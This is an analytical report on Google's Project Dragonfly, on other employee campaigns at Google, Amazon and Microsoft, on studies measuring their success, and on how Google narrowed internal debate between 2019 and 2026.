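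Executives finally discussed Dragonfly at the TGIF meeting on 16 August. One of the top questions on Dory the night before was whether Google had lost its ethical compass, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Google employees protest secret work on censored search engine for China*, a reprint of a New York Times story. Pichai told staff, "We are not close to launching a search product in China", according to a transcript quoted in Bloomberg's *Google CEO Tells Staff China Plans Are 'Exploratory' After Backlash*. Brin said he first learned of the project from the press.

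Somebody at the meeting was passing these remarks to a New York Times reporter, who posted them on Twitter within minutes. Her posts then appeared on a large screen in front of the audience. An employee at the microphone swore at the unknown leaker and told them to leave, and some of the audience applauded. In *Insiders say the press leaks during Google's all-hands meeting backfired*, Business Insider's sources said that sympathy in the room swung to management, and that the executives now had an excuse to say nothing more of substance about China. Google later cited leaks from meetings as a reason to hold fewer of them.

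Pichai's reassurance was misleading. Four weeks earlier, Ben Gomes, the head of search, had told the Dragonfly team that he hoped to launch in six to nine months and that the product should be ready to be "brought off the shelf and quickly deployed". The Intercept reported the contradiction the day after Pichai spoke, in *Google Executives Misled Staff in Meeting on China Censorship* (2018), and published the full text of Gomes's remarks in October, in *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google's Official Story on China* (2018).

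### Signing in public

The organisers had kept their campaign inside the company because they thought private negotiation would work better, but they changed their minds when executives refused to answer questions. In an open letter published on 27 November, they called their leaders' response so far "unsatisfactory" and asked the company to cancel Dragonfly (Google employees, 2018). Amnesty International, the human rights group, protested outside Google offices in eight cities on the same day.

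Eleven people signed at first. By the next afternoon 445 had signed, including two directors, 36 managers and 70 senior engineers, according to The Intercept's *Hundreds of Google Employees Tell Bosses to Cancel Censored Search* (2018). The total reached 649 by the end of the week. This was less than half the number who had signed in August, but many of the August signatories were anonymous. In Granovetter's terms, signing a public attack on one's employer by name has a much higher threshold than signing anonymously, so the lower total isn't evidence that opposition had shrunk.

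Two days after the letter, The Intercept published Zunger's account. Liz Fong-Jones, the engineer who had drawn attention to Maven, responded by asking colleagues to pledge money for a strike or mass resignation. She said they had pledged $100,000 within three hours, and she had offered to match that sum. The strike would go ahead if Google launched Dragonfly without a proper review of its effects on privacy, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Some Google staff members collect money for strike fund*.

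### The dispute over 265.com

By then, the privacy team had for some time been in its own dispute with Dragonfly's managers over 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google bought in 2008. China's internet filters, known as the Great Firewall, block Google's search engine but not this site. The site forwards visitors' searches to Baidu, China's leading search engine, but Google apparently stored them first.

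Dragonfly's engineers obtained large sets of these queries, which showed them what people in mainland China search for. They used the data to build the censorship system:

1. They took a sample of real queries from 265.com.
2. They looked at the websites that Google would list in response to each query.
3. They ran those websites through a tool called BeaconTower, which checked whether the Great Firewall blocked them.
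4. They compiled the blocked sites, thousands in all, into a list that Dragonfly would remove from its results.

Google's rules tightly limited the analysis of people's searches, and privacy staff were supposed to review any such work. Nobody told them about Dragonfly's analysis, and they learned of it only when The Intercept reported it in August 2018. One source said they were "really pissed". They confronted the executives in charge of Dragonfly, and after a series of discussions, managers told the engineers that they could no longer use the data, according to The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation*.

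The engineers had to switch to searches that Chinese speakers had typed into Google in countries such as the United States and Malaysia. Those users search for different things than people in mainland China, so the team could no longer refine its results for the product's intended users. Google then moved several groups of engineers to search projects for India, Indonesia, Russia, the Middle East and Brazil. One source called the 265.com data "integral to Dragonfly" and said losing it had stopped progress. By mid-December, two sources considered the project effectively over.

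### Why a gatekeeper could do what a petition could not

Executives could refuse the petitioners' request, though at the risk of more bad feeling, but the privacy team was enforcing a rule that the company had already accepted. To overrule the team, an executive would have had to decide openly that Google's limits on the use of search data didn't apply to a favoured project. The rule also had some legal backing, because an order from the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, required Google to run a comprehensive privacy programme. Nobody has reported that the reviewers invoked the order, and it may not have covered queries typed in China, but a company under such an order has good reason to avoid a documented breach of its own privacy rules.

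The reviewers' complaint was also much narrower. Staff could argue endlessly about whether a censored search engine is better for Chinese users than none, and several hundred of them took Google's side. The reviewers raised a question of fact, which was whether engineers had analysed people's searches without a review. An executive who was enthusiastic about China could admit that this had happened without changing position on censorship. The remedy also took away something the engineers needed for their daily work, whereas they had kept the same data and instructions after the 1,400 signatures.

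Formal authority can't be the whole explanation, because Zunger had it in 2017 and executives worked around him. He was predicting harm from a product that didn't yet exist, while his successors in 2018 could point to a breach that had already happened. Almost nobody knew in 2017 that executives were sidelining the reviewers, but after August 2018 they could expect the press to report it. The privacy team also learned of the breach from a leak. The protesters and leakers therefore probably gave the reviewers much of their influence, even though the petition failed.

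ITPro's *Google's secret Project Dragonfly finally 'terminated'* quotes Amnesty's secretary general, Kumi Naidoo, who found it "worrying" that Google had reportedly shelved Dragonfly over internal process and not over human rights. The drawback of a victory on procedure is that executives can correct the fault. Google could have submitted the 265.com data for review, accepted some restrictions and started again.

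### Politicians, rights groups and Beijing

Google also faced heavy outside pressure. Six senators from both parties condemned Dragonfly in August 2018, and 16 members of Congress wrote to Pichai in September. On 4 October Vice President Mike Pence called on Google to end development immediately. Morris (2018) noted in *Google Employees Revolt Against Censored Search Engine for China* that the White House had also urged the company to abandon the project. Fourteen human rights groups had objected too. Google answered them on 26 October, but the groups complained in Citizen Lab's *Open Letter* that it had not addressed their main concerns. The pressure made a launch riskier but did not stop the work straight away, and in early October engineers were still developing Dragonfly on management's instructions.

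The need for Chinese approval is a more serious rival explanation. Google could not launch without it, and managers told the Dragonfly team that the main barrier was the trade war between the United States and China, which had slowed the talks. The Intercept (2019) published a December 2018 message in which Caesar Sengupta, one of the project's leaders, wrote to the team that "Back in July we said at our all hands" that they could not make much progress for now. If Sengupta was right, the slowdown began before the leak, and neither the petitioners nor the privacy team caused it.

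The evidence from July is mixed. Gomes asked the team to be patient and talked about freezing parts of the product until there was an opportunity to launch. But he also wanted to finish as soon as possible, and in late July managers reportedly told engineers to get Dragonfly ready to launch within weeks. Sengupta also had a motive to date the slowdown early, since an executive winding down a project after an employee protest would rather not credit the protest.

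Google hadn't launched Dragonfly by August 2018 because Beijing had not yet given permission. Opposition from staff and politicians better explains why Google cut off the project's best data and then moved its engineers away, since Gomes had wanted a finished product ready for when permission came. Sources told The Intercept that the privacy dispute had stopped progress, and that the leaks and the backlash inside and outside the company also appeared to have forced executives to shelve the project. The staff's influence on the outcome is less certain than in the case of Maven, because Beijing might never have allowed Dragonfly to launch anyway.

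### When Dragonfly ended

In December 2018, Pichai told Congress that Google had no plans "right now" to launch search in China, but he would not rule out a later launch. That month, Sengupta told the team that Google would assign them to other parts of its budget. Google did not announce to staff that the project had ended, and some did not believe it had.

A group of employees who had never worked on Dragonfly began to monitor its code on Google's internal systems. They counted about 500 changes in December and more than 400 in January and February 2019 combined, and found about 100 workers still assigned to Dragonfly's budget. They took this as a sign that development was continuing. The Intercept reported their findings on 4 March.

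The figures fit a project winding down at least as well as they fit one still under way. The monthly number of changes had varied between about 150 and 500 since August 2017. December was at the top of that range, and January and February, averaging a little over 200, were near the bottom. Managers had told engineers to finish their current tasks before moving, which would produce a burst of changes followed by a decline. The 100 workers were also far fewer than the roughly 300 involved at the project's height. Even one of The Intercept's sources said, "I still believe the project is dead".

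An employee quoted that month in TechRadar's *Google conducts secret reviews of Project Dragonfly* was describing staff appraisals. Managers were keeping Dragonfly documents out of the usual appraisal system so that only a committee that knew about the project could decide on promotions. This shows that Google was still keeping past work on Dragonfly secret, not that it was developing the product again. Reports of the secret "reviews" still added to the confusion, and ITPro treated them as evidence that Google had revived the product.

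Google told The Verge, also in March, that "there's no work happening on Dragonfly". On 16 July 2019 Karan Bhatia, its vice president of public policy, told a Senate committee, "We have terminated Project Dragonfly". A spokesperson said work had stopped before the hearing (Harding, 2019, *Google Has 'Terminated' Project Dragonfly, Its Censored Chinese Search Engine*). Google most likely stopped active development in December and spent the next few months closing the project down. Dragonfly counts as cancelled on the outcome scale, but Bhatia did not promise that Google would never build a censored search engine again. There is also no sign that Google granted the permanent say in ethical reviews that the 1,400 signatories had asked for.

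### The effects of secrecy on dissent

Secrecy held back open dissent for about 18 months. With Maven, the wider workforce found out five months after Google signed the contract. Staff on Dragonfly did object. At least one left partly because of the project, and another refused to work on it, according to The Intercept (2018). But they could not tell their colleagues why, so nobody could see how many others agreed. A source said Beaumont's ideal was for most people to learn about Dragonfly on the day it launched. He came fairly close, since the leak came only five to eight months before the planned launch.

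When staff found out, the secrecy angered some of them more than the product. The engineer whose memo described the partner's access to data opposed the censorship but hated "the culture of secrecy" around the project even more, The Intercept reported. The memo appeared on an internal ethics mailing list on 5 September 2018. Google's human resources department then ordered employees to delete their copies, in emails with hidden trackers to show when each person had read them.

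Employees were also upset that they might have contributed to the project without knowing it. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, points out that Google could have used research scientist Jack Poulson's work on improving its search systems in Dragonfly without telling him. Poulson spent a month asking managers where the company's ethical limits lay, then became one of about five people to resign over the project by mid-September. At least six more employees left between December and March, partly over Dragonfly and how executives had handled it. Colin McMillen, co-creator of Memegen, quit in that period and complained that the leadership had "really closed down communication".

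Secrecy also led Dragonfly's engineers to use the 265.com searches without asking for a privacy review, and the project lost its data because of that breach. If they had asked first, privacy staff might have approved a restricted version of the work, and would then have had much weaker grounds for stopping it in 2018.

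## Campaigns at other companies, 2018 to 2020, and attempts to count results

Google gave up both Maven and Dragonfly after its staff objected, but those outcomes may not be typical. Between 2018 and 2020, staff at Google, Amazon and Microsoft ran four other well-known campaigns about AI and government customers. Only one got a quick result, and the company gave up very little by agreeing to it.

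### Google's external ethics council

In March 2019 Google announced a council of outside experts to advise it on the ethics of AI. Google employees, joined by academics and other outside supporters, called for the removal of one member, the head of a right-wing think tank, because of her record on LGBT people and immigrants. Their letter gathered 2,556 signatures, according to *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024). Google dissolved the whole council in early April, days after the letter appeared.

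Staff had asked Google to remove one member of the council, but Google dissolved the whole council. Removing only her would have meant publicly expelling a conservative while Republican politicians were accusing the company of political bias, and keeping her would have prolonged the revolt. Dissolving the council avoided both problems, but it also removed a group of outsiders who might have criticised Google's products.

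A reasonable argument against the petition is that a council advising on technology used by the whole public has good reason to include people whose politics most Google engineers dislike. The signatories could reply that someone with her record was badly placed to judge how AI might harm the same groups.

Google never revived the council, and it counts as cancelled on the outcome scale. But the council had only an advisory role, and no product or revenue depended on it. The episode is weak evidence about deployment decisions, because it shows only that staff could embarrass Google into retreating quickly when the company had little to lose.

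### Amazon and face recognition for the police

Rekognition is an Amazon service that finds and matches faces in photographs and video. In 2018 Amazon employees wrote to Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, asking him to stop selling Rekognition to the police. They feared it would become a surveillance tool used against people who were already heavily policed. Amazon continued the sales and defended them by pointing to uses such as finding missing children. In March 2019, a group of 45 researchers also called on the company to stop.

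Amazon paused police use of Rekognition in June 2020, two years after the staff letter. A police officer in Minneapolis had killed George Floyd a few weeks earlier, and people across the United States were protesting against police violence. Two days before Amazon's pause, IBM had announced that it was leaving the face recognition business.

About 250 Microsoft employees, some of whom had seen the police response to the protests in Seattle, emailed the company's leaders to demand that it cancel its contract with the city's police department. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan report that Microsoft ignored this demand but soon afterwards banned the use of its face recognition software.

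Three companies with different histories of staff protest therefore took similar steps at about the same time. The national protests explain this much better than a letter Amazon had ignored for two years. The letter may have made the pause easier by giving executives a ready-made policy, but nobody has produced evidence that it did. Amazon did not make the changes staff had asked for in 2018. The 2020 pause was a real change, and Amazon later extended it indefinitely, but staff deserve only a small part of the credit.

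### Microsoft, immigration enforcement and the Army

In the summer of 2018, while US officials were separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border, employees at several technology companies released open letters against working for the immigration agencies. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) suggests that the policy may have prompted the letters. Microsoft staff wanted the company to cancel its contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In July, two of them gave the chief executive, Satya Nadella, a petition with more than 300,000 signatures, about 500 of them from employees.

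Nadella had already told staff that Microsoft supplied the agency with ordinary office services such as email and had no part in separating families. The company kept the contract. The government had meanwhile ended the separation policy after a public outcry, which removed the most urgent reason for the protest.

Nadella's reply addressed what the software did, but the petitioners objected to the customer. Supplying email to an agency that is doing something terrible helps it to function. But a company that accepts this reasoning has to judge the conduct of every customer, which may be why executives resist it even when the contract is small.

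Microsoft employees also objected to a product when they campaigned against the military use of HoloLens, a headset that lays digital images over the wearer's view of the world. Microsoft had a $479 million contract to adapt it for the US Army, with the stated aim of making soldiers more lethal. In February 2019, about 290 employees signed a letter demanding that executives cancel the contract. Chief executive Satya Nadella publicly declined within days. Microsoft kept the programme until 2025, when the defence company Anduril took it over.

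This case differed from Maven in two ways that probably mattered. The HoloLens contract was worth about thirty times Google's share of the original Maven deal, and the 290 signatories made up roughly 0.2 per cent of Microsoft's 130,000 staff, compared with about 5 per cent at Google. Microsoft had also said in 2018 that employees with ethical objections to military work could ask to move to another project. The policy is humane, but it also reduces employees' leverage, because those who can avoid the work without resigning have less reason to threaten to leave.

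### Nadella's case for supplying elected governments

Nadella said that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that people in democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Voters can remove a government, legislators control its budget, and courts can stop it from breaking the law. If a few hundred Microsoft engineers could decide what equipment the Army buys, a choice about national defence would pass to people whom voters can't remove.

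Such a veto would also not always serve causes the protesters like. Engineers who disliked environmental regulation could refuse to supply the regulator on the same grounds. Technology staff are also an unusual group. *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) found that AI developers differ markedly from the general public in their values and political outlook. Soldiers, who have no say in which wars they fight, would suffer much of the harm from worse equipment.

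The argument shows that a company may supply an elected government, but not that it must. A supplier that declines a contract doesn't overrule the voters, because the government can usually buy from someone else, as the Pentagon did with Maven. The objection about vetoes becomes serious only if every capable supplier refuses. Winning an election also doesn't make a policy right, and the government that separated the families at the border was an elected one.

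Microsoft hasn't treated the principle as absolute either. It withheld face recognition from police forces that answer to elected officials, and in 2025 it restricted what an Israeli military customer could use. So the company does judge how democratic governments use its products. It disagreed with staff about what to restrict and who should decide.

### Studies that compare cases

Only one of the four campaigns succeeded quickly, and it concerned an advisory council, which suggests that Maven may have been unusual. A few famous disputes are too small a sample to show this, but several researchers have studied larger sets of cases.

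Belfield surveyed activism between 2013 and 2019 by what he calls the AI community, which includes academics and campaigners as well as company staff. He chose examples to illustrate three areas (autonomous weapons, the ethics and safety of AI, and organising by employees) and used no fixed test of success. Some of the successes he lists have little to do with dissent inside companies. For example, 50 researchers boycotted a South Korean university over a suspected autonomous weapons project, and the university soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons.

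Belfield credits the successes to a shared culture and to the scarcity of people who could do the work. Estimates of the worldwide supply of AI specialists at the time ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and newcomers to the field could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. He adds that companies that sell to the public, such as Google, are easier to embarrass than those that sell mainly to large clients, such as Palantir. This might help explain why Microsoft, which had sold to governments and businesses for decades, did not give in.

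But the explanation is based mostly on campaigns that won. AI specialists were also scarce at Microsoft and Amazon, where staff campaigns failed, so scarcity alone can't be enough for a campaign to succeed. Belfield acknowledges that the immigration campaigns were not clearly successful, but he doesn't compare them systematically with the others. The people who signed at Microsoft may have been easier to replace than those who objected at Google, though nobody seems to have checked.

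He expected universities to train more specialists, which would weaken their bargaining position unless demand grew at least as fast. He also thought companies would depend less on rare skills if they moved from research to applying existing methods.

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, who run an archive of protests by technology workers called Collective Action in Tech, counted more systematically. They built the archive by searching news databases and adding cases from organisers, reporters and the public. To be included, an action must involve at least two current or recent employees who share a cause of wider public interest and have taken it beyond their own group. They recorded more than 300 actions from 2010 to 2020, 25 of which involved AI.

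The study didn't score whether the 25 cases succeeded. It examined why workers protest together, and found that they tend to do so when other ways of influencing a decision have failed or don't exist. Workers justified their claim to a say in three ways: the system harmed them, they felt responsible for how others used their work, or they knew the system better than anyone else. In one case, data labellers were asked to tag photographs of home interiors, some of which showed people naked or changing clothes. The labellers raised the problem on an internal message board, concerned that the people in the pictures might not know about the surveillance.

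Only some of the 25 actions resemble Maven. The list includes Uber drivers who sued over an algorithm that fired people, and food couriers in China who struck over how their apps calculated distances. In eight of the actions, all at Google or Microsoft, staff opposed their own company's work for particular customers. Maven appears to be the only one of those eight in which the company gave up the contract that staff opposed. Microsoft, for instance, bid for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract despite an open letter from employees.

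Eight cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the list is incomplete. It leaves out the 2018 letter from Amazon staff about Rekognition. It also leaves out the Dragonfly letters, perhaps because the archive's editors did not class a censored search engine as AI.

### Later counts

Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, covered fewer companies but counted a broader range of actions, including those one person can take alone, such as resigning or suing. Starting from 11,859 American newspaper articles, he and a second reader identified 153 actions by workers at Google and Microsoft up to March 2025. Anonymous leaks made up 22 per cent, and petitions and discussions on internal forums another 22 per cent. The most common cause was working conditions, at 28 per cent. Opposition to war and support for the Palestinians together accounted for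 14 per cent.

The number of reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell, though Abdalla warns that the fall could reflect newspapers losing interest. He also writes that successes have become rarer, partly because companies now retaliate more and sign contracts that don't let them withdraw under staff pressure. He may well be right, but the count can't confirm it because it records only what workers did and when, not whether they succeeded.

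A different study, *No Simple Fix* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024), did measure results. It examined 71 incidents in which an AI system had harmed an organisation's own workers, drawn from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. It counted an incident as fixed if the employer corrected the system, stopped using it or compensated the people affected, and as not fixed if the study found no evidence either way. By this test, employers fixed 26 per cent.

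These were mostly complaints from people the system had hurt, such as teachers an algorithm had rated unfairly. An employer can often settle a complaint like that without giving up a customer. A petition's chance of stopping a military contract is therefore probably lower than 26 per cent.

### Why press reports give a distorted sample

All these counts depend heavily on news coverage, so they mostly miss objections that managers accept early or staff drop. They also over-represent companies that reporters find interesting. In the Collective Action in Tech archive, seven American companies account for 58 per cent of all actions. The archive's founders searched only in English and believe the press under-reports protests at smaller companies and outside the United States.

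A hypothetical example shows how badly counts based on press reports can mislead. Suppose staff across the industry raise 100 objections in a year and managers quietly grant 30. Staff take ten of the refusals to the press and win two of those disputes. The true success rate is 32 per cent, but a researcher working from newspapers sees only the ten public disputes and calculates 20 per cent. If managers quietly granted only five objections and everything else stayed the same, the true rate would be 7 per cent, but the researcher would still calculate 20 per cent.

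The bias can also work in the opposite direction. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan point out that employers like to publicise internal complaints they have dealt with, to look responsive. When an employer ignores a complaint, workers often move on to a lawsuit or a protest, and the press reports that instead of the original complaint. In two groups of incidents where workers had used internal channels, employers resolved all seven complaints. The researchers distrust this result, which suggests that unresolved complaints seldom become public as complaints and is weak evidence of how well internal channels work.

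The published counts are useful for showing what people protested about and how, but they can't give the share of objections that succeed. A fall in reported protests could mean that staff objected less, that companies controlled leaks better, or that editors lost interest.

### Objections that never became public

Surveys can capture objections that newspapers did not report. For *A New Digital Divide?*, Miklian and Hoelscher (2025) asked 421 software developers in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024 what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms in their work, for example by building a security feature that could be used to spy on citizens. Seventy-four per cent said they would build it anyway, and 26 per cent said they would refuse or take the matter higher. The sample was not representative, and the proportion who would actually object may be smaller, because refusing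 is easier in a survey than at work. More than half of the respondents had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, which suggests that many people have misgivings but do the work anyway.

In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues examined what happened to such misgivings. In 2022 they surveyed 115 people, most of them experienced software engineers, and interviewed 21 of them about their concerns over systems they had been asked to work on. People with a story to tell chose to take part, so the study can't be used to estimate how common each outcome is. But it covers workplaces the press rarely reports on. Only one interviewee was working at a very large technology company at the time, and many were contractors or worked for firms outside the technology industry.

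The response to a concern depended heavily on how much of the business it called into question. One engineer found an error in the safety simulations for construction cranes, and his company investigated it thoroughly and welcomed the correction. On another project, the same engineer noticed that rounding map coordinates could wrongly deny people flood insurance, and he suggested that the software flag borderline addresses for a further check. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. An interviewee at a payday lender saw no point in raising his concern, because it amounted to "asking to shut down the business".

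This fits the earlier finding that managers respond better to suggested improvements than to warnings. It also makes Maven more surprising, because employees who object to a military contract are asking the company to give up revenue, and no technical change would satisfy them.

Some employees got their way by hiding their ethical reasons. One researcher was worried about bias and surveillance from software that identifies people from photographs. He told his managers that the team was too short-staffed for such a hard problem, and persuaded them to build software that only checks whether two photographs show the same person. Anyone reading the company's records would see a decision about resources and no sign of dissent.

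Threatening to leave worked when the person was hard to replace or the risk was obvious. An engineer on hospital software refused to rush out an update that he thought endangered patients, and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Another contractor resigned and later heard that the client had cancelled the project. But a respondent who turned down a contract on principle saw the company hire someone else, and wondered whether it would have been better to take the job and do it badly.

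Widder and colleagues use these accounts to dispute Belfield's picture of an organised AI community. Several of their interviewees worked on AI, but none described themselves as organised or as part of a shared AI culture. Many felt alone. Objecting was harder for people with family responsibilities, debts, or visas that would force them to find another job quickly or leave the country if they lost their job.

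A few people affected the product without telling anyone. One respondent, asked to build a system for getting bulk email past spam filters, deliberately wrote a poor version.

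## How companies restricted internal debate, 2019 to 2026

Google's employees organised against Maven and Dragonfly using company tools, including mailing lists, Memegen, Dory and TGIF. Google changed all of these between 2019 and 2026. The changes made it harder for staff to ask executives awkward questions in front of colleagues and to see how many others wanted an answer. Google never banned criticism of its projects, and many employees would accept the reasons it gave for most of the changes.

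### The August 2019 rules

Google first wrote rules for internal discussion in June 2018, after the row over James Damore's memo on diversity. Employees could face discipline for attacking colleagues or for discussion that was "disruptive to a productive work environment". Volunteer moderators had to work out what counted as disruptive, according to Engadget's *Google hopes to quell internal fighting with new rules* (2018).

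Google expanded its rules on 23 August 2019. It told staff that a "raging debate over politics or the latest news story" did not help build community, and that their main responsibility was the work it had hired them to do. *Google Cracks Down on Internal Political Debates* (Morris, 2019) reports that employees could still "respectfully question and debate the company's activities", but had to speak "with good information" and avoid misleading statements that could undermine trust in Google's products.

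It is reasonable to expect employees who criticise a project to have good information about it, unless the company is hiding the project. Very few people at Google officially knew about Dragonfly before the press revealed it. An engineer who criticised it in August 2018 based on a news story would have been largely right, but she could not have proved it, and the people who could were under orders not to talk.

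Google also added people and software to enforce the new rules. It had thousands of message boards, mostly email lists on a topic, and one employee moderated each. Business Insider's *Google's new community guidelines tell employees not to talk politics* reports that a new community management team would help these moderators, and that any reader could now flag a post as confidential, rude or discriminatory with one click. Google set no fixed penalties and judged each case separately, so employees couldn't know in advance what penalty a flagged post might bring. Facebook had introduced similar limits on political and religious talk that January.

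A spokesperson told Business Insider that the old procedures were inadequate for a full-time workforce of more than 100,000. Google also cited "a year of increased incivility" and said employees wanted clearer rules, according to Axios' *Google curbs politics at work with new guidelines* (2019). Morris lists harassment and trolling on internal platforms among the grievances behind the previous year's staff protests, so some of the activists had also wanted Google to step in.

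Two months later, Google hired Miles Taylor, who had been chief of staff to the US homeland security secretary. Karan Bhatia, Google's policy chief, told staff that Taylor had played no part in separating migrant families at the border. BuzzFeed News then published emails showing that Taylor had helped shape the secretary's talking points on the detention of migrant children. Gallagher (2019) reported in *Some employees chafe as Google's new internal rules take hold* that employees posted memes accusing Bhatia of misleading them and that moderators deleted at least two. Google had already removed a question about the appointment from Dory before a company-wide meeting.

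The moderator who deleted the memes said the board did not allow personal attacks, including memes meant to make Google unwelcoming for a co-worker. A Google engineer told Gallagher that the deletions were censorship. Both had a point. A crowd mocking a new colleague by name can amount to harassment, but staff also wanted to know whether a senior executive had told them the truth, which is hard to ask without naming him. Moderators left up a meme that mocked the moderation itself, so they weren't deleting all criticism.

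### A monthly meeting with a narrower agenda

In mid-November 2019, Pichai told Google staff by email that TGIF, the weekly company-wide meeting, was "not working in its current form". From 2020 it would be held monthly and cover product and business strategy, and staff could ask questions only about the topics under discussion. Separate town halls would cover "important workplace issues", according to Li (2019), in *Google moving away from weekly ‘TGIF’ company-wide meetings following leaks*.

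Accounts differ on whether TGIF was still weekly when Google made it monthly. Engadget's *Google scales back town hall meetings following leaks* describes it as fortnightly, which would mean a drop from about 26 meetings a year to 12. The narrower agenda probably mattered more than the lost meetings. The Maven organisers had made sure that somebody asked about the contract every week. Under the new format, executives could keep a military contract off the agenda and then treat any question about it as off topic. The question might not have fitted the town halls either, because a dispute about a customer is not obviously a workplace issue.

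Li reports that Pichai's main reason was a "coordinated effort" to leak each TGIF, which he said had made candid discussion difficult. Leaks were a real problem, as the Dragonfly meeting had shown. But Pichai gave staff his misleading assurance at that meeting before the audience learned that someone was leaking his remarks. Although he may have expected a leak, the episode suggests that executives had other reasons for holding back.

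Pichai also wrote that only 25 per cent of staff now watched TGIF, compared with 80 per cent a decade earlier. The audience had still grown, from roughly 16,000 people to at least 25,000, because Google had about 20,000 employees in 2009 and more than 100,000 in 2019. The figures fit his other explanation, the company's size, better than a loss of interest. "Our scale is challenging us to evolve," he wrote, as quoted in iStart's *Tired of leaks, Google scales back its Friday meetings, says leaked document*.

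Google was also tightening access to documents. That week Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, reminded staff to open papers marked "need to know" only if their work required it. The Washington Post reported that Google had put two employees on leave. The company accused one of searching for and sharing confidential documents unrelated to their job, even after being warned. It accused the other of tracking the calendars of staff in departments that included the team overseeing Memegen. Google dismissed both later that month, along with two colleagues.

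This policy affected employees' ability to find out what the company was doing, which they had to know before they could debate it. The employees who counted changes to Dragonfly's code in early 2019 had never worked on the project. Doing the same a year later would have been much riskier.

### Moderators and closed mailing lists

In September 2020, Google required most owners of its discussion groups to train as moderators, monitor posts, and keep conversations "inclusive" and in line with the group's stated purpose. According to Forbes' *Google Reportedly Tightens Internal Message Board Guidelines* (2020), management cited a rise in complaints about harassment and discrimination on the internal message boards Dory and Memegen. The community management team acknowledged that some posts had repeated racist stereotypes or insulted colleagues for their nationality. The company attributed the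 increase in complaints to difficult world events and to heavier use of the boards by people working from home.

The duty to moderate gave people who run lists a reason to shut down heated threads. They have their own jobs to do, are now answerable for what hundreds of other people write, and can close a thread much faster than they can read it fairly. The requirement to stick to a group's purpose also makes it harder for employees to share news. An engineer who learns of a military contract can't easily mention it on a list about databases, even though the people there may be the ones building the system. Forbes puts the number of groups at 75, far below the thousands of boards that Business Insider described a year earlier, so the new duty may not have applied to many smaller lists.

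Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned from Google over Project Maven, told the journalist Beatrice Nolan in 2026 that the company had learned from Maven and had "started to crack down on internal communication". She said it had closed many mailing lists and the internal social network, and that organising was now harder.

She left in 2018, so she must have learned much of this from former colleagues. The closures may also have had a commercial cause. She may have meant the internal version of Google+, which Google closed to the public in 2019 and whose successor for businesses it closed in 2023, because few people used them. Whatever the motive, organisers who lost a mailing list with several thousand subscribers would have to find their readers again, and a list that size takes years to build.

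Some employees have gone back to using paper flyers and signs. *Google Employees Push Back on Government Surveillance Contracts* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a Google engineer called Alex who joined a campaign in late 2025 after seeing colleagues hand out flyers in the San Francisco office. Angela, who works in advertising, sits in a company café beside a sign inviting people to ask about Google's work for the immigration agencies. A flyer reaches only people who walk past, and they can't tell from it how many others agree.

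### Votes and questions in 2024

In February 2024, Google began working to remove the thumbs-down button from Memegen, along with the figures showing how popular other people's memes were. Management said the button made employees feel bad and the figures made Memegen feel too competitive. The New York Times' *Google to Tone Down Message Board After Employees Feud* links the decision to arguments over the war in Gaza. Employees had been voting down posts they disagreed with so that colleagues wouldn't see them. The company's moderators called coordinated downvoting a "bullying tactic" and reported a dramatic rise in complaints during the second half of 2023.

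There is a good free-speech argument for removing the thumbs-down, since a few dozen determined people could use it to bury a colleague's post. The previous November, Muslim, Arab and Palestinian employees had complained in an open letter of abuse, retaliation and a double standard over who could speak (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Google workers accuse the company of Israel-Palestine double standard*, 2023). Hiding the popularity figures, by contrast, does nothing to protect an unpopular post, and it removes the count from which, on Granovetter's threshold model, hesitant people could see that they would not be alone.

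The change seems to have been less thorough than staff feared. Memes that 404 Media saw in May 2026 had visible upvote totals, including one of more than 400. Google either kept some of the totals or later restored them.

In April 2024 Google also replaced Dory with an AI system called Ask. Employees still submit questions, but Ask groups similar ones and summarizes each group. Staff can read the originals but vote only on the summaries, and executives answer those, according to *Google now uses AI to moderate staff meetings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024).

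Suppose 50 people ask why Google is selling a particular service to a particular army after promising not to, and another 50 ask how it chooses its government customers. A fair summary of all 100 questions might be "How does Google assess government contracts?" Everyone would recognise the subject, but the first 50 people would be counted as supporting a milder question than the one they asked. An executive could answer it by describing the review process, without mentioning the army or the promise.

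Employees complained about this, and one said that management was trying to "avoid engaging with any specifics". Google replied that Ask reduced repetition, that executives still faced direct questions on tough subjects, and that twice as many employees were now asking and voting. Fewer than 1 per cent of its roughly 180,000 employees, or fewer than 1,800 people, had asked a question at TGIF in 2023. Both accounts could be true, because a system can attract more questions and still make them less pointed. Some employees thought Ask made little difference, since executives had been giving vague answers for years.

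### Posts about immigration enforcement in 2026

In early 2026, after federal agents had killed three people, Google staff began a petition about the company's work for the immigration agencies ICE and Customs and Border Protection. More than 900 had signed by 6 February, when Google declined to comment to Bloomberg Government (*Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts*, 2026). About 1,500 had signed by mid-March.

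Blood in the Machine, a newsletter about technology and labour, reported that Google was deleting Memegen posts about ICE and sending warnings to the people who wrote them. Employees told the newsletter that executives had also ignored requests to discuss the contracts. In the newsletter's article *Google is censoring anti-ICE speech in the workplace*, an organiser called Alex said that many colleagues agreed with the petition but were afraid to sign it, and that "the expectation of retaliation is very widespread". He also blamed recent layoffs for the fear.

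Alex appears to be the same engineer whom Hendrix interviewed a month later, so the two accounts overlap and rely heavily on one organiser. He told Hendrix that the best questions on internal forums never got answers. He recalled that when an executive did respond to one about government work, the reply was about Google's partnership with NASA. Angela had campaigned openly in the café for about two months without a warning from her managers, though all staff had received a general message about political activity and not claiming to represent Google.

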